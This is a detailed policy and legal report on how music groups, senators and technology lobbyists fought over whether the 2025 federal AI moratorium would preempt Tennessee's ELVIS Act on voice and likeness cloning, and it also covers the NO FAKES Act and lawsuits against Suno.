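# The Music Industry's Campaign to Protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act from the 2025 Federal AI Moratorium

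## The ELVIS Act and the proposed ban on state AI laws

In May and June 2025, the United States Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The proposal, usually called the moratorium, was part of a tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1). It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Music groups opposed it because it threatened state laws against AI imitations of a person's voice, above all Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first fought the moratorium, then agreed to a five-year version with its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025, the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. How much credit the music industry deserves depends partly on whether the ELVIS Act was ever in real danger, which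 depends on the wording of the Tennessee statute and the federal texts.

### What Tennessee changed in 2024

The ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) amended and renamed the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, a right-of-publicity law that let people control the commercial use of their identity. The earlier wording, which Justia's *2019 Tennessee Code* (2019) reproduces, barred the use of a person's name, photograph or likeness without permission to advertise, raise funds or sell things. It did not cover voices, so an advertiser could hire someone to imitate a singer's voice without breaking the statute, although Tennessee's judge-made law might have given the singer a claim.

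The law also benefits heirs, which explains some of its history. Jennifer Rothman, a legal scholar who tracks publicity rights, wrote in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* (2024) that Elvis's legacy had long shaped it. The right lasts for ten years after death. After that, an estate can keep it indefinitely by using it commercially, but loses it after two years of disuse.

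Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) added voice to the law's protections and defined it as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. It also made more people liable. A victim can now sue anyone who publishes, performs or transmits their voice or likeness knowing that they did not authorise the use, even if no advertising or sale is involved. Anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness is also liable if they know that the individual did not agree. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act*, a law firm's analysis, calls the two clauses a novel form of secondary liability, since they reach people who did not make the imitation.

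Under the ELVIS Act, a record company may sue without waiting for the artist if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings.

A court can order the defendant to stop, and can have the offending material impounded and destroyed. The winner recovers actual damages plus any profits from the misuse, and triple that sum if the victim is a member of the armed forces. The law also carries a criminal penalty, which mattered later. The old statute had already made unauthorised use a Class A misdemeanour. The marked-up statute in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) shows that the legislature left that clause alone while rewriting the subsection it refers to. Read literally, the misdemeanour now covers knowing publication and toolmaking. A defence lawyer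 could argue for a narrower reading, because the new clauses refer to liability "to a civil action" and do not expressly define "unauthorized use".

The exemptions cover news and sports coverage, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and portrayals of a person as themselves in a film or video, unless the work creates the false impression of an authentic recording. They apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so a broadcaster relying on one must first establish that protection. The old law exempted news, public affairs and sports outright.

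Sponsors introduced the ELVIS Act in the Tennessee House on 24 January 2024, and it passed the House on 4 March and the Senate on 7 March, according to DataGuidance's *Governor signs ELVIS Act into law*. Both votes were unanimous. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March, and it took effect on 1 July. The Tennessee Governor's Office announcement, *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024), described it as the first law of its kind in the country and credited the state's music industry with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of output.

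MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that the statute never uses the term AI, despite all the talk of it at the signing. The statute refers to simulations, algorithms, software and "other technology", so an impressionist using a microphone and no AI can also violate it.

### A cloned voice, and who answers for it

Suppose a company trains a model on a Nashville singer's recordings without her consent and sells it as a tool for making songs in her voice. A customer uses it to make a fake song and uploads the song to a streaming service, also without her consent.

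The customer is the easiest defendant because he made the singer's voice available to the public and knew that she had not authorised it. Earning nothing from the song is no defence. The toolmaker clause covers the company because its product exists to produce one identifiable person's voice. The streaming service is liable only if it knew the use was unauthorised, which becomes hard to deny once the singer's lawyers have written to it. Phelps Dunbar, another law firm, thought the publication clause was probably aimed at social media companies, but noted that a radio station could also be liable if it knowingly aired an advertisement with an unauthorised voice clone. The singer can sue any of these defendants, and so can her label if she is under an exclusive contract.

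The case against the company would be weaker if it sold a general music generator that could imitate thousands of singers, including this one, because producing her voice might not be the generator's "primary purpose or function". Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* left open how courts would read those words, and advised makers of generative tools to use contract terms forbidding unauthorised imitation. The company might still be liable under the publication clause if delivering a song to a customer counts as making the voice available to the public, but that is also untested.

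*From Graceland to Capitol Hill*, a law firm's review of the ELVIS Act's first year, found no judicial opinions on the Act. So when Congress took up the moratorium in 2025, neither side could cite a ruling on what the Act covered.

The first suit to draw wide attention did not involve AI. In November 2025 Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over the voice in a football commercial, which the estate attributed to a professional Cash tribute singer, according to The Licensing Letter. In its answer of 8 May 2026, Coca-Cola denied infringement and raised the First Amendment and preemption by existing federal law, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*.

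AI cases against Suno, a company whose software generates songs from written prompts, followed in 2026. The songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in Massachusetts on 31 August, with claims under the publicity laws of Tennessee and many other states. They say that typing a musician's name into Suno works as a "retrieval key" for that musician's identity. Suno has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*).

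On 6 November 2026, the holders of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in California under the ELVIS Act. They submitted nearly 50 recordings and said the voice in some of them was "readily identifiable" as Presley's, which is the Act's wording (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Suno replied that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists and screens uploads for misuse (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). As of mid-November, no court appears to have ruled on what the Act means.

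### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 13 May 2025, and the full House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, a margin Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, called razor-thin. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, quoted its wording in *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years, state and local governments could still pass, but not enforce, laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium defined an AI system as any tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI, which plainly includes voice cloners.

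The exemptions are where the drafting gets difficult. One of them protects a law that meets three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures so as to ease its adoption;
- it puts no substantive requirement on AI, civil liability included, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems that do comparable things;
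- any fee or bond it charges is reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and comparable systems.

The word "and" joins the three conditions, so read literally, the text would protect a generally applicable law only if that law also existed mainly to help AI along, and hardly any consumer-protection or publicity law does. The sponsors can hardly have wanted that. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, interpreted the text more broadly, so that general laws, such as those against deceptive practices, could still apply to AI on equal terms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought a similarly broad reading was reasonable for state privacy laws, but she told The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that nobody could count on courts to adopt it when the moratorium was so sweeping.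 Supporters of the moratorium later relied heavily on this exemption to argue that the ELVIS Act was safe.

A separate exemption preserved any provision of state law "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. Tennessee's statute makes the same conduct both a misdemeanour and grounds for a lawsuit, so "to the extent that" could be read as preserving the whole provision or only the criminal prosecution.

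Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that under the moratorium states could still prosecute people who spread sexual deepfakes, but victims would lose their right to sue. She also listed the ELVIS Act among laws the moratorium "could" preempt, on the ground that they specifically mention AI. The Illinois and Utah laws on her list do name generative AI, but the ELVIS Act does not specifically mention AI, so the memo is weaker evidence of a threat to the act than it looks.

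### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The ban faced a procedural obstacle in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget measure, can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, such a bill cannot include provisions that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds, and the presiding officer rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the chamber's non-partisan expert on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A plain order to the states to stop enforcing their laws neither spends nor saves federal money. Even Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted one national standard for AI, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the House version could get through.

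Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of a grant. His text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal programme of broadband grants to states, and offered it only to states that paused their AI regulation, as Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported. This gave the ban a budgetary purpose, because federal money now depended on it. But the text also let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that did not comply with the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). The government had already committed BEAD's $42.45 billion to the states, and some had begun to spend it.

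By 23 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had approved a revised version. Axios (2025) reported that it was now called a "temporary pause". Democrats on the committee obtained the nine-page text and gave it to the press the next day, and the committee released it on 25 June. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and did not target existing BEAD funding, so a state that wanted to keep enforcing its AI laws could decline the $500 million. That sum had been in the bill since 5 June, but Cruz said he had narrowed the penalty from a state's whole broadband grant to its share of the new money.

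Cantwell did not believe Cruz's claim that the revised moratorium didn't target BEAD funding. Her statement, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), said the new language still held $42 billion "hostage". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) described the two senators as having a $40 billion disagreement. BEAD does not divide its money evenly among states, but an even split among fifty gives a sense of scale: $500 million comes to $10 million each, and $42.45 billion to about $850 million. Most states could turn down $10 million to keep laws they cared about, but very few could risk losing $850 million.

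The two sides disagreed over whether the conditions, and the power to take money back, applied only to the new grants or also to those the states already held. The revised text still amended the BEAD programme instead of setting up a separate fund, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the billions already granted were still at risk. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* described the point as unsettled and expected courts to decide which state laws the measure would block. This uncertainty was itself a problem for a state considering refusal, since it might learn the answer only after refusing. In Tennessee, the singer whose voice was cloned and her label would have had no say in the state's decision.

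Democrats were still seeking changes when the Senate began its final round of amendment votes on 30 June. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware proposed deleting any language that would undermine access to affordable broadband, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted BEAD to connect every home, business, library and school before any of its money went to AI infrastructure, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats eye BEAD reconciliation amendments as votearama begins* (2025).

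## The music industry's case and how it lobbied

Music groups objected mainly that the moratorium would override state laws before Congress had enacted federal protections. On 23 May 2025, the day after the House passed H.R. 1, a coalition of more than 180 creative organisations asked the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to reconsider the moratorium. In the letter, the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the coalition accepted that some rights need a national standard, so that protection does not depend on where a person lives and companies know which rules apply. But the campaign argued that Congress "typically enacts a baseline of federal protection" before it overrides state law, and had not done so this time.

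For cloned voices, this was largely true. Congress had recently passed the Take It Down Act, but it covers intimate images, and no federal statute gave people a general right of publicity. If the moratorium had blocked the ELVIS Act, the Nashville singer would have lost her main claim against the company that cloned her voice, and Congress would have given her nothing to replace it. The campaign offered no examples of what Congress typically does, but its argument hardly depends on them, since taking away a remedy without replacing it leaves victims worse off regardless. The argument does depend on the moratorium reaching laws like Tennessee's, and on that point the campaign was cautious, writing only that deepfake laws "would be at risk".

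The campaign was more specific about state laws that make AI developers disclose the material they used to train their models. It argued that without disclosure, creators would find it "difficult or impossible" to prove that a company had taken their work, even where federal copyright law already made the copying illegal. This argument was stronger than the one about voice cloning, because the moratorium's supporters could call the ELVIS Act a generally applicable law but could not say the same of a disclosure requirement that applies only to AI developers.

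The campaign also defended state proposals to curb biased AI systems and reminded the two leaders that artists bring jobs to every congressional district. It did not name the ELVIS Act.

### Who spoke up and who kept quiet

Thirty-three organisations signed the letter. They included the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys; the American Federation of Musicians, a union; SAG-AFTRA, a union for actors and other performers; and A2IM, which represents independent record labels. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), whose members range from small labels to global companies, did not sign. Neither did the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) or the Nashville Songwriters Association International.

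In June the American Federation of Musicians asked its members to email their senators. "Any moratorium on state AI regulations is harmful to working musicians," the union told them in *Eliminate State AI Regulation Ban from Reconciliation Bill*. A form letter on the campaigning website Action Network, *Remove State AI Regulation Ban in Reconciliation Bill*, used almost the same words. Neither appeal mentioned voice cloning or Tennessee, and without a count of the emails it is hard to say how much pressure senators felt.

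The Society of Composers & Lyricists did name the ELVIS Act, warning that the ban would override Tennessee's protection against voice cloning. Its appeal reached playwrights through the Dramatists Guild's *Action Alert Oppose AI Moratorium One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Another signatory, Songwriters of North America, later opposed even a compromise version of the ban in a letter to senators from its director, McAnally (2025).

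The RIAA appears to have first commented publicly on the moratorium in a statement after the Senate vote (RIAA, 2025), though it may well have lobbied in private before then. It may have stayed quiet in public because it wanted AI companies' help with its own priority, the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on deepfakes that Google, OpenAI and IBM already supported. Nothing on the record confirms this explanation.

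No public statement or letter on the moratorium from the National Music Publishers' Association has been found. In June 2025 the publishers' association posted news of its annual meeting and of a dispute over Spotify's payments to songwriters and publishers, in which Blackburn had criticised Spotify. The Nashville songwriters' association seems to have been equally quiet about the moratorium. Both had less at stake in the ELVIS Act than performers did, because the 2024 law added protection for voices, and publishers and songwriters earn most of their money from compositions. That cannot be the whole explanation, since other songwriters' groups spoke up.

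### Blackburn's hearing and the June briefing

On 21 May, two days before the coalition sent its letter, the industry got a sympathetic hearing on deepfakes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, which Blackburn chaired. According to the Recording Academy (2025), the witnesses were the country singer Martina McBride and representatives of the RIAA, YouTube, Consumer Reports and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. McBride asked the senators to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would let people have a harmful deepfake removed without going to court.

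The RIAA's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, made the same request. In *Statement of Mitch Glazier* (2025), he called the bill "the perfect next step" after the Take It Down Act and warned that American artists had the most to lose from voice theft because the world listens to them most. His written testimony did not mention the moratorium or the ELVIS Act, although the House was to vote on H.R. 1 the next day.

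Blackburn called the ELVIS Act a "first generation" of the NO FAKES Act and said Tennessee needed its protections. Until Congress passed something "federally preemptive", she said, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things." Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025) quoted the remark on 2 July and dated it loosely to the month before. A news report reposted by the forum user Basic Glitch places it at a Senate hearing on a Wednesday, which fits 21 May.

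This was the campaign's basic argument, but Blackburn stated it as a condition. She would not object to overriding state law once a federal law protected artists, which left room for a deal.

At first, Senator Marsha Blackburn argued for protecting artists without mentioning the moratorium. Her column of 27 May, *AI Could Endanger the Music Industry. Here's How Congress Can Protect Artists* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), appeared five days after the House passed it. She described "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd that drew hundreds of thousands of streams. She contrasted it with a track by Randy Travis, who lost the ability to sing after a stroke and used AI to recreate his own voice. Her concern was consent, and her remedy was the NO FAKES Act.

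By 18 June the ELVIS Act had become a leading example of the state laws at risk. That day Cantwell and Blackburn held an online briefing with two state attorneys general, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Nick Brown of Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025) quotes Cantwell warning that the moratorium would erase hundreds of state laws, including the ELVIS Act. Blackburn said the moratorium would stop Tennessee from putting the act into practice. She added that in ten years without enforcement, someone could train a model on an artist's name, image and voice and create "an entire virtual you".

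Skrmetti, who would have had to argue the point in court, was more careful. He praised the ELVIS Act, then discussed older laws and cases in which companies had allegedly used AI to fix meat prices and rents. He said that some traditional laws clearly covered that conduct and that states "would have an argument under the exception in the moratorium". But he worried that technology companies could argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer-protection case involving an AI product. He did not say whether the moratorium would block the ELVIS Act, though Tennessee could have made a similar argument for it under the exception.

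Cantwell's own staff were unsure whether the moratorium would preempt laws protecting performers from AI copies. In the press release for the briefing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, they wrote that it would preempt laws on AI development and on deepfakes in political advertising, but only "possibly" those protecting performers.

None of the four speakers came from the music industry. The press release came out almost four weeks after the Human Artistry Campaign's letter, and its list of the moratorium's opponents included no music organisation, though it did include the AFL-CIO, the union federation to which some of the letter's signatories belong. Cantwell and Blackburn clearly found musicians useful as an example, but it is less clear that they were responding to pressure from music groups, since Blackburn had raised the ELVIS Act before the letter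 went out.

### Lobbying reports and a tax break

Federal lobbying reports give only a rough idea of what happened in private. Organisations report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but they do not have to divide the total between bills or disclose which side they took. They report campaign donations separately. The RIAA spent $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios, which noted that it had lobbied on the NO FAKES Act. The total covers copyright, trade agreements and other subjects as well as AI, and it is unknown how much, if any, went on fighting the moratorium. Meta spent three times as much that quarter.

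Another report for the same quarter probably belongs to Universal Music, one of the three major record companies. Amy Isbell signed the *Lobbying Report* (2025) for a company based in Santa Monica, California, where Universal has its main offices. The report's subjects, which include radio royalties and First Amendment protection for rap lyrics, also fit a record company. Isbell and a colleague lobbied both houses of Congress on H.R. 1.

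That does not prove they lobbied against the moratorium. H.R. 1 also contained the HITS Act (Help Independent Tracks Succeed), a tax break for recording costs, and a music lobbyist could have been working on that. Isbell listed H.R. 1 under arts, communications and copyright, alongside deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act, while under taxation she listed only taxes on digital services. This fits an interest in the moratorium better than one in the tax break, but it is weak evidence, because lobbyists may not sort their issues carefully and the HITS Act could plausibly go under arts.

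The tax break also gave the Recording Academy a reason to want H.R. 1 to pass. In its review of that summer's AI policy, the Academy counted the HITS Act and the removal of the moratorium as parts of the same "major win". It therefore needed senators to remove the moratorium without defeating the bill. For a Republican, that was much easier than voting against the president's main domestic bill.

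### The NO FAKES Act

The music industry opposed federal preemption in 2025 while lobbying for a preemptive law of its own. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas and stop states from passing some new laws on the subject. Blackburn, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and other sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025 at a press conference co-hosted by the Recording Academy, and released a revised version in May 2026. The RIAA, the NMPA, the Nashville songwriters, the musicians' union and all three major record companies endorsed it, along with OpenAI and YouTube, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

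The text Coons offered in committee, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. People could sue anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised replica of them or knowingly distributed a tool designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission. Platforms that host users' uploads would generally become liable only after receiving a valid notice or court order. Record companies could sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, much as they can in Tennessee.

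The Nashville singer would mainly gain a minimum award. The ELVIS Act sets none, so she may recover very little if a fake song earned nothing. The federal bill would guarantee her at least $5,000 per work from an individual and $25,000 from most companies. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill is narrower than Tennessee's law in one respect, because it covers only computer-generated imitations. It would not help in a case like the Cash estate's, where the voice allegedly belonged to a tribute singer.

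The preemption clause would block state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. It exempts claims that already existed under state law on 2 January 2025, including claims against distributors of cloning tools. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. The ELVIS Act would survive because it predates the cut-off, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) used it as an example of an exempt law. But if Tennessee added a claim in 2027 to cover a new kind of voice cloning, the federal law would probably override that claim.

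The moratorium would have suspended existing state laws on all areas of AI without replacing them. The NO FAKES Act leaves existing claims alone, deals with a single subject and creates a federal right in exchange for the limit on new state laws. The Human Artistry Campaign asked for this sequence, so supporting the bill is consistent with the campaign's letter. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, published in July 2025, Blackburn openly listed the NO FAKES Act among the preemptive laws that Congress should pass before it restrained the states.

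Some of the broader slogans are harder to reconcile with the bill. The musicians' union told its members that any moratorium on state AI regulation was harmful, but the bill it now endorses would permanently block most new state laws on digital replicas, whereas the House moratorium would have lasted ten years.

Cruz objected to the bill on free speech grounds. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he asked whether it might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams. The RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) likewise argued that it would secure freedom of expression and reduce litigation. The bill excludes news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody,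 except where a replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

But a platform would have to act long before any court decided whether a video was satire. To avoid liability, it would have to take down a reported replica as soon as feasible, and sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies. The 2026 version lets the uploader send a counter-notice, which must be signed in front of a notary, but the platform could still choose to leave the video down. To restore it, the platform would have to wait at least 14 days, and it could not do so if the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false complaint, or did not consider the exclusions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. That penalty should discourage careless complaints, but Cruz's concern is reasonable because a cautious platform would still have good reason to remove satire before checking whether an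 exclusion applied.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, with Cruz voting in favour. By then Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, was negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would preempt some state AI laws. "America needs one set of rules for AI," she said, according to ArcaMax, and she called the NO FAKES Act a critical part of those rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that considered the removal of the 2025 moratorium a mistake, wanted Congress to handle preemption, deepfakes and child safety separately. Its paper *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) warned that tying preemption to bills on the other two issues could sabotage the debate on all three. Cruz told Trump that summer that the package had no realistic path through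 the Senate.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, though he offered to work with her on it. Coons protested that the bill had already gone through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". As of early December 2026, the bill still appears to be awaiting a vote in the full Senate, and the federal baseline that music groups asked for in May 2025 does not yet exist. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

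## The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to stop states from regulating AI separately while Congress settled on a national policy. The idea seems to have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A year later he and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made the fullest case for the moratorium in R Street's paper on the House text.

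Supporters of the moratorium began with the number of bills. In the first five months of 2025, American legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI, most of them in the states. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and well over a hundred other business groups, four of them from Tennessee, argued that a company selling one product nationwide will build it to satisfy the strictest states, so customers elsewhere get the restricted version even if their own states passed nothing. Cruz similarly argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* that no single state should set the rules for the whole country.

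The figure of 1,000 overstates the problem because it counts bills, and most bills never become law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. Thierer did not distinguish between bills and laws when he wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

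Supporters also said that state AI laws conflicted. When Obsolete asked for an example of two laws that no company could obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. Different definitions don't mean that the laws contradict each other, but a company has to pay someone to work out which definitions cover its product, and a startup can afford this less easily than Google can.

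Frazier and Thierer illustrated the burden on small developers with pending bills in New York and Illinois, each of which would have imposed its own reporting rules and outside audits. The Chamber added that a quarter of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries, although these owners would be users of AI, not developers. In a letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025), signatories including groups for women and Asian American business owners asked for time to write rules workable for small firms.

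The New York bill is a weak example, since it applied to developers of powerful models, which few startups build. The Center for American Progress argued that large companies stood to gain at least as much as small ones. A narrower pause could have addressed much of the concern. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had suggested pausing only state laws on the development of the most advanced models until national standards existed, which would have left the ELVIS Act in force.

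The constitutional argument was stronger. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Moreno told Fortune, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. But the music groups objected to Congress suspending state rules before it had written national ones, and that power does not settle whether it should.

Frazier and Thierer answered that complaint with two precedents. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from shutting companies out of the telecoms market, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped them from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. They wrote that Congress did not replace the state rules with a new federal regime in either case. These examples show that Congress sometimes overrides states without offering a substitute, but they are weaker support for doing so for a whole technology. The Center for American Progress pointed out that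 the tax law covered one well-defined activity, while the moratorium reached employment, health care, housing and elections. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing."

Cruz's other main argument was competition with China. AppleInsider reported that Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, also called the moratorium important "in the race against China". Obsolete replied that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has been catching up anyway. This dispute has little to do with Tennessee's law, since making a company pay for selling copies of a singer's voice would hardly slow the development of advanced models.

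### Lobbying by technology companies

Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz treated the ban as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Most companies let trade associations speak for them. Pickering lobbied for the ban on behalf of INCOMPAS members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which cited the Financial Times. But Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, argued publicly against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

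In the last week of June, many industry lobbyists went to Congress to win over Republicans. Marc Andreessen, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, campaigned on social media. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on advertisements.

The companies had far more money than the music groups. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the campaign group Issue One, Minkin found that eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Meta spent $13.8 million of that. As with the RIAA's spending, these totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

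AI companies had asked for less earlier that year. In submissions to the White House, OpenAI wanted preemption alongside a voluntary national framework, and Google wanted a single national framework for the most advanced models. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies all wanted it but feared looking greedy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument". He objected, much as the Human Artistry Campaign had, that states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy as a backstop.

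### Was Cruz right about the ELVIS Act?

By late June, the ELVIS Act was influencing some Republican senators' views of the moratorium. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said that Blackburn feared the text might deny "copyright protections", and that he was waiting to see whether she and Cruz could agree. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she would probably side with Cruz if laws like the ELVIS Act were safe. Cruz insisted on 26 June that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee". Privacy Daily published all three remarks the next day in *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*.

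Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee had been making similar assurances. Its *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said that the revised version would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws, such as those on intellectual property. Its *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said the language "explicitly preserves" state authority over publicity and likeness, which was probably an overstatement. That press release is undated, but it seems to predate the five-year compromise, since it quotes supporters of a ten-year ban and does not mention the compromise. Thierer's account suggests that the text did not name publicity rights until the compromise.

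Until then, the Act's safety depended on the exemption for generally applicable laws. Thierer thought publicity laws had always qualified. The statute's text supports this view well, since it never mentions AI, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that its protection of voices could cover any unauthorised use. Frazier and Thierer had advised states to write technology-neutral laws if they wanted to keep them, and Tennessee had already done so. The two also cited a presumption that Congress does not displace states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to, but conceded that lawyers dispute whether it applies when a federal law expressly overrides state law.

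Supporters could also cite the exemption for criminal penalties, but only under the House text. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the House added it after consulting consumer protection groups, partly to preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the moratorium, pointed out that the Senate version of 5 June left the exemption out. Cruz was talking about the Senate text, so he could not rely on the ELVIS Act's criminal penalty.

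The case against Cruz relies on Tennessee's reasons for passing the law. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) uses the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that does not name AI but was plainly written in response to it. Bullock wrote that no one knew how courts would classify such a law, and that they would probably disagree. In June, he and a colleague had been more pessimistic, writing in *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) that laws like Tennessee's "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs". They were analysing the compromise, which added a test of "undue or disproportionate burden", so their conclusion may not apply to the earlier texts. According to *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Haykel's group listed the ELVIS Act among the laws that the ban might affect, not among those it was most likely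 to block.

The answer may differ from one clause of the Act to another. The Nashville singer's claim against the customer who uploaded a fake song in her voice does not depend on how he made the recording. He would be just as liable if he had hired an impressionist. He could argue that a law on AI's outputs regulates AI, a broad reading that Haykel thought possible. But the exemption should defeat that argument, unless a court read its three conditions so literally that almost no ordinary law could meet them. Cruz was probably right about this claim under both the House and Senate texts.

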